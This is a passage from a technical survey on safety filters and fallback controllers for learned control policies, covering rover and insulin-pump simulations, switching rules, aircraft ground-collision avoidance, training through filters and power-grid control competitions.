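One example is a simulated rover that drives among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s and must be able to stop 0.2 metres from any of them. At full speed it needs another 0.2 metres to brake, and the designers add 0.01 metres for parts of an obstacle that lie between the sensors' lines of sight. The fallback therefore takes over if the policy's next action would bring a rover at full speed within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It hands control back only when the distance reaches 0.81 metres. The rover travels at most 0.08 metres per step, so it needs at least five steps to cover the 0.4 metres between the two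 thresholds.

In Phan and colleagues' rover example, the fallback stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading and drives until it has enough space to meet the exit threshold. Braking alone would leave the rover next to the obstacle, so it would never reach that threshold. In other examples, Phan and colleagues simulate the policy for a fixed time and hand back control if it would not trigger another takeover. A poor hand-back rule reduces performance but not safety, as long as it never returns control while the takeover condition holds.

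While the fallback drives, the policy runs in "shadow mode". It continues to propose actions, and a simulator calculates where each one would have led. An action that would have triggered a takeover earns a reward of −20,000, and the program uses these results to adjust the policy at every step. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and controlled the rover for about 71,000 steps. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions:

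| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Met the takeover condition | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 retraining updates helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover had met. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results measure improvement on one course.

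Late takeovers are especially dangerous in Phan and colleagues' other main example, an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin, because the fallback can turn off the pump but can't remove insulin the patient has already received. They deliberately used a poorly trained policy, and the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs. They retrained the policy during those runs, and the fallback did not have to take over in any of the remaining 9,600.

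### Learning the switching rule itself

A rule that keeps the system in states from which the fallback can recover may also exclude safe behaviour. Suppose a car's fallback always brakes to a stop. Stopping on the tracks at a level crossing would be dangerous, so the rule would never let the car start to cross, even if the policy could drive across safely. Miller and colleagues give an abstract example of the same problem, in which this rule never uses the policy although the policy alone would be safe.

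Their solution is to train a second network by reinforcement learning to choose between the two controllers at each step. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it chooses the policy and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state:

penalty = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

Here r_max is the highest reward per step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. Miller and colleagues replaced n with the episode length in their experiments. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.995 and n = 400, the penalty is about −1,485. Even after discounting over 400 steps, it cancels the highest possible total reward of 200, so an unsafe run can't have a positive total reward. They prove that if the best achievable total under these rewards is at least zero, a switching rule that achieves it is safe.

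The proof applies to the exact optimum, but training a neural network only approximates it. Miller and colleagues therefore tested the networks during training and selected the best performer among those that had stayed safe. The table shows how often each switching rule used the policy in 100 random trials per scenario. The comparison rule calculates which states the system could reach under the policy.

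| Scenario | Learned switching | Forecast-based switching |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a circling leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four vehicles following a leader, with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither switching rule violated a safety constraint in these trials. The learned rule used the policy more than the comparison rule did in three scenarios and less in the other two, where training had evidently not found the best rule. The comparison rule also had no safety guarantee, except in the car scenario, because it checked whether the policy would cause a collision, not whether the fallback could still recover.

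The learned rule's advantage comes from predicting what the policy will do, so engineers must retest the rule whenever they replace or retrain the policy. A rule based on the fallback's safe set doesn't need this retesting.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

Different fallbacks may suit different situations. Jäger and colleagues' 2026 robot has two versions of regulated pure pursuit, with target speeds of 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s. The slower version can recover from more states, while the faster one usually recovers sooner. For each range of path curvature, the designers precomputed the states from which each version could return the robot to the path without exceeding the limit.

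The program estimates the curvature of the path ahead and considers only the matching sets of states. This gives the main controller more freedom than a single set that has to be safe on every bend. The main controller stays in charge as long as at least one of the two fallbacks could recover from the predicted state. When neither could, the fallback that passed the previous check takes over, and the faster one may later replace it. The main controller regains control once the robot is close enough to the path in both position and heading.

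In the idealised simulations, the two fallbacks together let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before a takeover, compared with 0.41 metres for the slower version alone and 0.39 metres for the faster one. But on the physical robot, with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the combination exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers, while the single fallbacks never exceeded it in 86. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to switches to the faster version during recovery. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, all three arrangements stayed within the limit.

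The choice also depends on estimating the context well. If the program estimates curvature from a long stretch of path, it can miss a sharp bend and take over too late. An estimate from a short stretch is sensitive to noise and causes needless takeovers. With a long stretch and a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an outdoor urban track while controlled by a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

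### Experience with aircraft, data centres and cars

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the longest service record of the systems described here. It overrules a human pilot rather than a learned policy, so it is only an analogy. Its designers measured how late a takeover came by the seconds left until even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

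The system's designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which helps explain why preventing collisions comes last. The system therefore doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can also select smaller safety margins for low flying. The system is latched and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues report that these priorities were critical to the system's acceptance.

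The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of aircraft. The counts show that the rule saves lives, but they omit needless activations and missed dangers.

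In data-centre cooling, the main controller can be a learned system. DeepMind and Google announced in 2018 that neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the networks predict how possible settings will affect energy use, and the program discards settings in which it has low confidence. The local control system checks the selected settings before applying them, and operators can return control to conventional rules at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, but that figure doesn't show how often the rules had to take over.

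*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports takeover figures for a self-driving car. Its planner learned to imitate human drivers from 300 hours of recordings. A rule-based layer checks each planned path for physical feasibility, traffic violations and likely collisions. If a path fails, the layer generates alternatives, such as keeping a set distance or making an emergency stop, and picks the acceptable one closest to the planner's path. The table shows events per 1,000 simulated miles.

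| Event | Planner alone | Planner with fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Driving counted as passive when the car was well below the human driver's speed and had fallen behind the human's position. Vitelli and colleagues regard the increase in passive driving as necessary to reduce collisions. The planner alone had a collision about every 11 miles, although coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road counted as a collision. They did not test the rule-based layer without the planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the learned planner added.

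A road test also covered more than 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, 150 miles would produce 0.7 collisions on average, so the test was too short to confirm the safety improvement.

Vitelli and colleagues describe a failure in simulation that resembles the delivery robot's late takeovers. The planner had moved the car close to the dividing line, which the rules allowed because they set no minimum distance from it. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance.

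## Training the policy with the expert or the filter in the loop

Whether the rules run during training affects what the policy learns to propose, and so how often a filter or fallback has to intervene. Engineers can train the policy alone and add the filter at deployment, or train it with the filter running. If the filter runs during training, they can also subtract a penalty from the reward each time it intervenes.

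Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal through a narrow gap or by a longer detour, and the filter keeps it out of the gap. A policy trained without the filter learns to use the gap, so when the filter is added at deployment, the robot stops in front of the gap and may stay there. A policy trained with the filter learns to take the detour. But it may learn to drive at walls at full speed, because the filter always brakes in time and the reward doesn't penalize late braking. A penalty for interventions removes that incentive, though a large one can make the robot avoid harmless situations near the filter's limits.

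In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training with the filter, using a simulated car rewarded for driving fast around a circle within fixed boundaries. A policy trained with the filter earned an average return of 19.2 and never left the boundaries. A policy whose actions were filtered only at deployment earned 9.0, and 1.6% of its runs were unsafe. The filter was a neural network that learned alongside the policy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second policy's many unsafe proposed actions made it harder to train a good filter.

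### Which action the learner should record

A learning algorithm learns from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a filter replaces an action, the record could contain either the proposed action or the executed one.

Suppose a car is close to an obstacle, the policy proposes to accelerate, and the filter brakes instead. Recording the proposed action would make accelerating look safe here, which is false for the car without the filter. This matters for algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which estimate the action values Q(x, a) from stored records. For the estimates to describe the car without the filter, the records must contain the executed action. In Berthelot and colleagues' cautious method, a random draw determines whether the expert or the policy acts. When they recorded the policy's proposal even if the expert had acted, the return on the water tanks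 fell from about 240 to 210.

However, if the same filter will always stay in place, it is correct to record the action the policy proposed. The engineer can then treat the filter as part of the car, so "accelerate" means "press the accelerator and let the filter respond". The resulting policy is valid only with that filter.

Recording the executed action causes trouble for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that assumes the current policy chose the recorded actions. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating with probability 0.9 and braking with probability 0.1, and the filter turns every acceleration into braking. The car brakes either way, so the proposal makes no difference and the average update for this state should be zero. Let A be the amount by which the outcome beat the learner's expectation. A record of braking changes the policy's preference for braking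 by 0.9·A, and a record of accelerating changes it by −0.1·A. The average updates are

- with proposed actions: 0.1 × 0.9·A − 0.9 × 0.1·A = 0
- with executed actions: 0.9·A

In the second case, any error in the learner's expectation pushes the policy towards braking or away from it, for no good reason.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, deal with this problem for recovery controllers that take over whenever a robot leaves a set region. Their update follows

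∇J = E[ (Σ 1(sₜ in region) · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)) · total return ],

where the indicator 1(·) is one inside the region and zero outside. The sum skips the steps at which the recovery controller acted, but the total return includes their consequences. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this is an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the combined controller. The recovery controller doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so its share of the probability disappears when they differentiate.

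The proof requires the takeover to depend only on the state, so it doesn't cover a filter that responds to the proposed action. In the car example, skipping the overridden steps would delete every record of a proposal to accelerate and keep only the proposals to brake.

### How a policy comes to depend on its filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest early study of these choices, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. When they tried to reproduce earlier work on safe learning, they found that some comparisons had given the safe methods easier starting positions or tuned only those methods' settings. Correcting for this removed almost all the claimed improvements.

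Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in 88 set-ups, using ten random seeds for each set-up. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The set-ups differed in the learning algorithm (PPO or SAC), the type of filter, the use of penalties and the recorded action. They tested each finished agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. An agent depends on its filter if its results get much worse when the filter is off.

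The next table gives their results for PPO on two-dimensional docking. The filter, a region-based switch to a fallback, enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. Docking counts as a success if the spacecraft arrives slowly enough, even if it broke the speed limit on the way.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps in violation per run, filter off |
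|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed actions recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 |

The agents trained with a filter but no penalty docked almost as often when the filter was off, but they broke the speed limit in about two thirds of their steps. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much they relied on the filter. Training with a penalty nearly eliminated the violations, with or without a filter. In the last row, the runs without the filter lasted only 18 steps on average, and nearly all of those steps were in violation. Recording the executed action stopped PPO from improving in almost all the experiments.

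On the same docking task with a simulation-based switch, agents depended more clearly on the filter. Agents trained without a penalty succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. A penalty narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty did equally well with or without the filter. Only some seeds produced dependent agents, so an engineer has to test each finished policy with the filter off.

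Hamilton and colleagues conclude that penalising violations without a filter was the most reliable way to train, and that combining a filter with a penalty is best when the training itself has to be safe. They also conclude that PPO benefits more from filtered training than SAC does, but the evidence for this comparison is weaker because the docking rewards were designed with PPO in mind and SAC struggled with the task in every training setup.

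### When training through a filter loses nothing

These experiments left open whether a filter limits what a policy can eventually achieve. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. Let Ω be the largest safe set, and let an action be safe in state s if it is certain to keep the system in Ω. A filter φ is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω:

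- φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second condition makes the filter least restrictive, meaning that it never changes an action unnecessarily. Oh et al. treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner records the actions it proposes.

The best return achievable with the filter on equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter doesn't change a policy that proposes only safe actions, and it can't be higher because the filter makes any policy's behaviour safe. A policy trained to within ε of the best return with the filter is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the same filter stays on at deployment.

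The filter must also stay fixed, and its output may depend only on the current state and proposed action. A fallback that keeps control for a minimum time breaks this condition, because its action depends on when it took over. Adding the timer to the state solves this problem. The theorem also assumes that every run starts in Ω and that the learning algorithm comes close to the optimum, which nobody can guarantee for large neural networks. It does not cover how long training takes.

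By the same argument, a policy trained with a filter that is safe but too strict can be optimal only among the behaviours the filter permits. Suppose a robot has two safe routes, one that takes 60 seconds and passes 1 metre from a wall, and another that takes 80 seconds and passes 3 metres from it. A filter that requires 2 metres of clearance excludes the faster route, so training cannot bring the time below 80 seconds.

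### Testing the theorem's premises on learned filters

Engineers rarely have a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method for computing the largest safe set doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, while their test problems have more than 40 observations. They therefore trained a fallback and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them. One relies on the network's estimate, and the other uses simulation to check that the car can still stop safely.

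A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive around a circle inside a square wall in the other. The simulation-based filter allowed no violations during training in any of the five runs per task. The filter based on the network's estimate allowed some, though fewer than unfiltered SAC or a method that limits the expected number of violations. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much return as those baselines, but the return of the best safe policy on these tasks is unknown, so the results don't show how close the policies came to it.

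Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test. In their simplest task, a mass on a line has to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward increases towards −2 and 2. The best policy therefore moves as close to the limit as it safely can, and its return can be calculated exactly as −219.4. With a learned filter, their policy reached −220.6, within 1% of the optimum, and stayed safe in every run that started from a recoverable state.

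Their filter is a network that chooses an executed action a′ in place of the proposal a by minimising

‖a′ − a‖² + λ · max(0, predicted harm of a′ + margin).

The first term favours small corrections, the second favours safety, and λ sets the balance between them. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter of normal, the return rose to −208.2, higher than the best safe policy's, but only about 0.01% of the runs were safe. Training through a faulty filter can therefore do more harm than the filter's average error suggests, because the policy gets a higher return by exploiting the errors.

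On a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas, the learned filter kept all but about two of 4,096 runs safe (99.95%). The policy kept 97% of the return it would have earned without a filter. A simpler hand-designed filter either gave almost the same return with about twelve failures, or had about two failures with a return about 8% lower than the learned filter's. In another test, a push at the start sometimes left the robot unable to avoid a violation, which broke the theorem's assumption about starting states. The learned filter kept 85% of those runs safe, compared with 22% without a filter. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety or performance of their deployed controller.

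### CBF-RL, training that aims to make the filter unnecessary

A filter that stays on at deployment needs computing time and an accurate estimate of the state, and a walking robot may have neither. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore train a policy with a filter and a penalty, and then remove the filter. The filter is a control barrier function, the type described earlier that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set. For a robot that directly controls its velocity v, and whose distance to the nearest obstacle is h, the penalty is

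r = min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where dh/dt is the rate of change under the policy's proposed velocity and v_safe is the filter's correction. The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The other terms together lie between −1 and 0 and depend on the size of the correction.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and proposes to approach it at 1 metre per second. With α = 1 per second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second. The first term is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. With σ = 0.5, the rest is exp(−1) − 1 = −0.63, so the total is −1.13. Yang and colleagues multiply this total by 100 in their navigation task, where moving at full speed towards the goal earns a reward of 20 per step, so the penalty for a large intervention far exceeds the reward for progress.

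They tested each policy in 1,000 random environments with obstacles:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained only with a filter did worse than a policy trained without one. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter. As in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, the penalty accounted for most of the benefit. The combined method's lead over the penalty alone, 92.7% to 91.9%, is smaller than the sampling error for 1,000 trials. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the lead grew to about four percentage points. Filtering also prevented collisions during training, but the penalty alone did not.

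Removing the filter still raised failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 trials. That may be acceptable for a robot that can't run a reliable filter, but the safe-set proof no longer applies, and the increase in failures is a reason to keep the filter wherever it works. Yang and colleagues also ran the combined policy without a filter on a physical humanoid. It avoided obstacles when commanded to walk into them and climbed 30-centimetre steps, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. These demonstrations didn't measure the failure rate.

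### SafeExplorer and the quality of the recovery controller

Every fall is expensive when a policy trains on a physical robot. In SafeExplorer, a recovery controller takes over when the robot leaves a region around its normal upright posture. The region starts small and grows during training. The policy learns from the masked update described earlier and also imitates the recovery controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

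Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten runs each: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

| Robot | Falls with PPO alone | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the recovery controller's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
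| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column matters because the recovery controllers also fell while learning. The larger reductions apply if a suitable controller already exists, or if engineers reuse one controller for many tasks.

On Ant, 8.7% of the recoveries ended in a fall, yet all ten runs reached the target reward. Versions that didn't restrict imitation to successful recoveries reached it in at most two of ten runs. On HalfCheetah, the version with only the unbiased update earned the lowest reward of all the variants.

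A poor recovery controller can be more dangerous than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the policy from learning its task. This may be because the policy keeps entering states from which recovery fails and never learns to avoid them by itself, a cycle that Daneshmand and colleagues describe on Ant. They recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before training any policy with it.

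After training, the policies differed in how much they still depended on recovery. With recovery switched off, the Ant policy kept a high reward and fell about a tenth as often as one trained with PPO alone. The Go1 policy performed worse without its recovery controller, which was still active in about 5% of steps at the end of training.

### Five ways of using an expert, on four tasks

An expert can also speed up learning when safety isn't the main concern. Berthelot and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, all built on SAC, so that only the use of the expert differed:

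- **IBRL** executes whichever action has the higher estimated value, the expert's or the policy's.
- **EDGE**, their own method, chooses between the two at random and favours the one with the better cautious estimate.
- **Residual SAC** adds a bounded correction to the expert's action.
- **JSRL-curriculum** lets the expert control the first part of each episode and shortens that part to nothing during training.
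- **JSRL-training-time** lets the expert control the system for an initial share of training, then hands over to the policy for good.

Each method got 30 trials to tune its settings and then trained for a million steps per run, with 100 seeds on the aircraft, water-tank (FourTank) and glass-furnace tasks and 50 on the running robot. Each run's score is its average return over the last 200,000 steps. The table shows the average score of the middle half of the runs, except in the first row, which gives the expert's mean return over 16 to 20 seeds.

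| Method | Aircraft | Running robot | FourTank | Glass furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 246 | 4,315 |
| SAC without an expert | −6,099 | 666.9 | 243.1 | 5,406 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 239.4 | 5,413 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 242.7 | 5,416 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 738.8 | 250.4 | 5,424 |
| JSRL-curriculum | 9,291 | 817.5 | 239.0 | 5,405 |
| JSRL-training-time | 9,651 | 773.5 | 237.2 | 5,409 |

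The expert helped most on the aircraft task, where a crash ends the episode. Learning without the expert failed, while four of the five methods that used it earned more than 90% of the maximum return of 10,000, about twice the expert's return. On the running robot, all five methods improved on learning without the expert by 11 to 23%.

On FourTank, the expert was as good as plain learning, and the best method beat plain learning by only 3%. The best method scored about 4 points above the expert, which is well within the uncertainty of the expert's score. On the glass furnace, the learning methods all beat the expert by about 25% and finished within 0.4% of one another, so using the expert hardly mattered. The paper's abstract says no method beat the expert on either task, which doesn't fit its figures for the furnace.

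A PID controller can respond differently to the same sensor readings because its integral term depends on past errors. Berthelot and colleagues gave the controller's internal state to every learner that used the expert. In a shorter test on the aircraft task, EDGE lost about 70% of its return without this state.

### Three failure modes and a decision rule

Berthelot and colleagues attribute the differences to three failure modes. The one that affects IBRL is what they call a critic blind spot. In any state where the expert's action has the higher estimated value, IBRL always executes that action and never tries the policy's. The estimate for the policy's action then goes out of date, although the policy relies on it to improve. This should matter most when the expert is strong, and IBRL did score slightly below plain learning on FourTank (one-sided p = 0.031). But both JSRL methods scored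 even lower without choosing actions this way, so the FourTank returns are weak evidence for the mechanism.

A shorter experiment on the aircraft supports this claim better. After 300,000 steps, always choosing the action with the higher ordinary estimate gave a return of 2,293. Choosing at random, with a preference for the higher estimate, gave 6,109. Always choosing the higher estimate but using cautious estimates gave 5,468, and EDGE, which combines both changes, gave 6,230. The disadvantage may mostly be slower learning, since IBRL finished slightly ahead of EDGE after a million steps.

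Residual SAC's correction is bounded, so it saturates when the expert is weak and can't make up for the expert's errors. With a strong expert, the bound is an advantage. On FourTank, the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps to reach Residual SAC's starting performance. The bound also helped when the researchers added sensor noise or a constant error to the expert's actions at deployment. Under these disturbances, Residual SAC was the only method with a positive return on the aircraft.

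JSRL-training-time is vulnerable to a bad expert because the expert supplies all of its early records and then never helps again. Berthelot and colleagues call this buffer poisoning. When they detuned the aircraft's controller, the method's return fell to −6,590, compared with −4,745 for EDGE. Both returns are very poor, so neither method is a safe choice with an expert this bad.

The researchers turn these findings into a decision rule based on the expert's return as a share of the return learning can achieve, whether failure ends an episode, and which disturbances the engineer expects.

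| Situation | Recommended | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at 90% or more, failure doesn't end the episode | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Expert at 60% or less, failure doesn't end the episode | IBRL or JSRL-curriculum | Residual SAC |
| Failure ends the episode | JSRL-curriculum or EDGE | Residual SAC |
| Expert badly tuned during training | JSRL-curriculum or EDGE | JSRL-training-time |
| Noise or biased expert actions at deployment | Residual SAC | none named |

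The rule comes from the same four simulated tasks that support it, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts the best method on another task. Only the aircraft task ends the episode on failure, and the two methods that score highest on it, JSRL-training-time and IBRL, are not the ones the rule recommends. The rule also ranks methods by return, not by how reliably they respect a constraint.

The expert's share is hard to measure in advance. Berthelot and colleagues define it as the expert's return divided by that of plain SAC, which an engineer could estimate from a short trial run. On the aircraft this gives 4,766 / −6,099, which is negative and has no useful meaning as a share. The 50% they report for that expert is its share of the best method's return, which an engineer learns only after training all the methods. The glass-furnace expert, at 80%, falls between the rule's categories. They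 recommend using the expert alone in that case, but even plain SAC's return was 25% higher in their table.

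## Measuring what the rules and the learning each contribute: power-grid control

Most of the grid controllers described so far were built for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. The entries combine hand-written rules, simulation and learned policies in different proportions, so their results give some indication of what each part contributes. However, few teams have run experiments that measure each part's contribution separately.

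### The task, the score and the opponent

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, in which a controller has to run a simulated grid for a week, in about 2,000 steps of five minutes. At each step it receives the state of the whole grid and can switch lines, rearrange substations or change the output of power stations. It can simulate an action before choosing it, but it doesn't know which lines will fail later. The run ends as soon as any customers lose power.

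The grids grew from 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). According to Artelys, the 2023 grid had 186 lines and 62 generators, and controllers could act separately in each of its three regions.

In 2020, a controller's final score was its average over 24 one-week scenarios that the teams had not seen. In each scenario, it scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that does nothing, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but no entry earned any of them. For example, a controller could score 40 by completing half the weeks and lasting only as long as the do-nothing controller in the rest.

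To imitate unexpected faults, the organisers added a simulated opponent that disconnects lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) explain its design in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. The opponent could attack 10 of the 59 lines. Once every 24 hours, at a random time, it disconnected one of them for four hours. The probability of choosing a line was proportional to its present loading divided by its average loading, so a line at twice its usual loading was twice as likely to be chosen as one at its usual loading. This opponent follows fixed rules, unlike the attackers in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), which learn to defeat winning agents.

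AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announces three contests for 2026, on power grids, railways and air traffic. The power-grid contest has a separate opponent in each of three regions, with 22 attackable lines in total. Attacks last two hours on average, with an average of 30 hours between them. The most loaded line in a region is four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded one. An attack can start only if all the attackable lines in the region are in service.

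Details such as the choice of opponent can reverse a result. With the 2020 opponent, a controller that only reconnected lines scored 10.76, while doing nothing scored zero. With the 2026 opponent, the same strategy did worse than doing nothing.

### Comparing a hybrid with its parts

An engineer needs results for the hybrid, the rules alone, the learned policy alone and doing nothing. If the hybrid completes 72 of 100 test weeks and the policy alone completes 55, the rules seem to add a lot. But if the rules alone complete 70, the policy adds very little. And if doing nothing completes 65, the test weeks were too easy to reveal much about either part.

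All of these runs must use the same scenarios and random faults, because luck has a large effect on the scores. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) ran each controller on the same 24 weeks with 30 different random seeds. The average score of their best rule-based controller ranged from 41.80 to 58.23, depending only on the seed.

Published comparisons rarely meet these conditions. Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* that earlier agents differ in architecture, actions and evaluation at once. Those agents' results therefore can't isolate the effect of a single design choice.

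### The 2020 competition and PowRL

On the 2020 track with the opponent, a learned agent from Baidu won with 59.26 points, and the best entry without learning came fifth with 41.38. On the other track, which tested unfamiliar mixes of energy sources, Baidu scored 51.06 and an expert system that simulated an ordered list of 200 switching actions came second with 49.32. Marot and colleagues write that such results limit the value one can attribute to machine learning. They also found that every learned agent in the top ten simulated its best proposals before acting, and that all the teams used rules such as doing nothing when no line was close to its limit.

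PowRL, the 2022 controller with the forecast-based gate, has similar rules around its learned policy, including one that reconnects lines when it can. Chauhan and colleagues compared PowRL with earlier entries on three sets of scenarios.

| Controller | Hidden test set | Public test set | Set without an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0.34 | 50.09 |
| Expert heuristic | 22.53 | 51.44 | 50.1 |
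| Huawei's learned agent | 52.42 | 3.96 | 51.1 |
| Baidu's learned agent | 61.05 | 61.06 | 96.4 |
| PowRL | 61.48 | 59.69 | 96.4 |

PowRL's lead of 0.43 points on the hidden set is far too small to rank it above Baidu's agent, given how much scores vary with the seed. The do-nothing run is necessary for interpreting the scores in the last column, where a score of 51 is only one point better than taking no action.

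The controllers differed more clearly in some individual weeks. In each of the two sets with an opponent, PowRL was the only controller to survive a December week with an especially strong attack. In the public set, only the expert heuristic survived one August week. Chauhan and colleagues attribute its survival to redispatch, which they had left out of PowRL because it is expensive. Adding redispatch to PowRL might help in such weeks without further learning. These are single runs, though, and another seed could change which controller survives.

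The expert heuristic is a separate controller with different actions, so its score doesn't show how well PowRL's own rules would do without the policy. Chauhan and colleagues do not report testing those rules alone. PowRL's advantage over the heuristic could come from its policy, its rules or its set of actions.

It is also unclear why the performance of Huawei's agent collapsed on the public set. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the agent had overfit to peculiarities of its training scenarios. But when Lehna and colleagues ran it on a newer version of the simulator, it did poorly on all 30 seeds even on the original competition's test scenarios. A change in the simulator may therefore explain the collapse at least as well.

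### Better rules catch up with a learned agent

Huawei's entry gives a more direct comparison because its learned agent was developed from a rule-based one. Whenever a line's loading exceeded 0.9, the rule-based controller simulated 208 switching actions and took the one with the lowest predicted loading. A neural network first learned to imitate this controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. On the hidden test set, the rule-based controller scored 44.69 and the learned agent 52.42, so learning seemed to add about eight points.

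Lehna and colleagues then improved the rules in two ways. First, they added a search for actions that keep the grid secure if another line fails. For each action, the program simulates the loss of each line in a selected group, records the highest resulting loading, and selects the action for which that figure is lowest. Suppose one action gives a loading of 0.85 now but 1.20 after a failure, while another gives 0.92 now and 0.98 after. The original controller would choose the first action, but the new search would choose the second. The search produced 300 actions, which the researchers added to the original 208. Second, they added a rule that returns substations to their original layout when the highest loading falls below 0.8.

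| Controller | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Older expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original rules | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Rules with the failure search | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Rules with the failure search and the return to the original layout | 48.90 | 4.67 |
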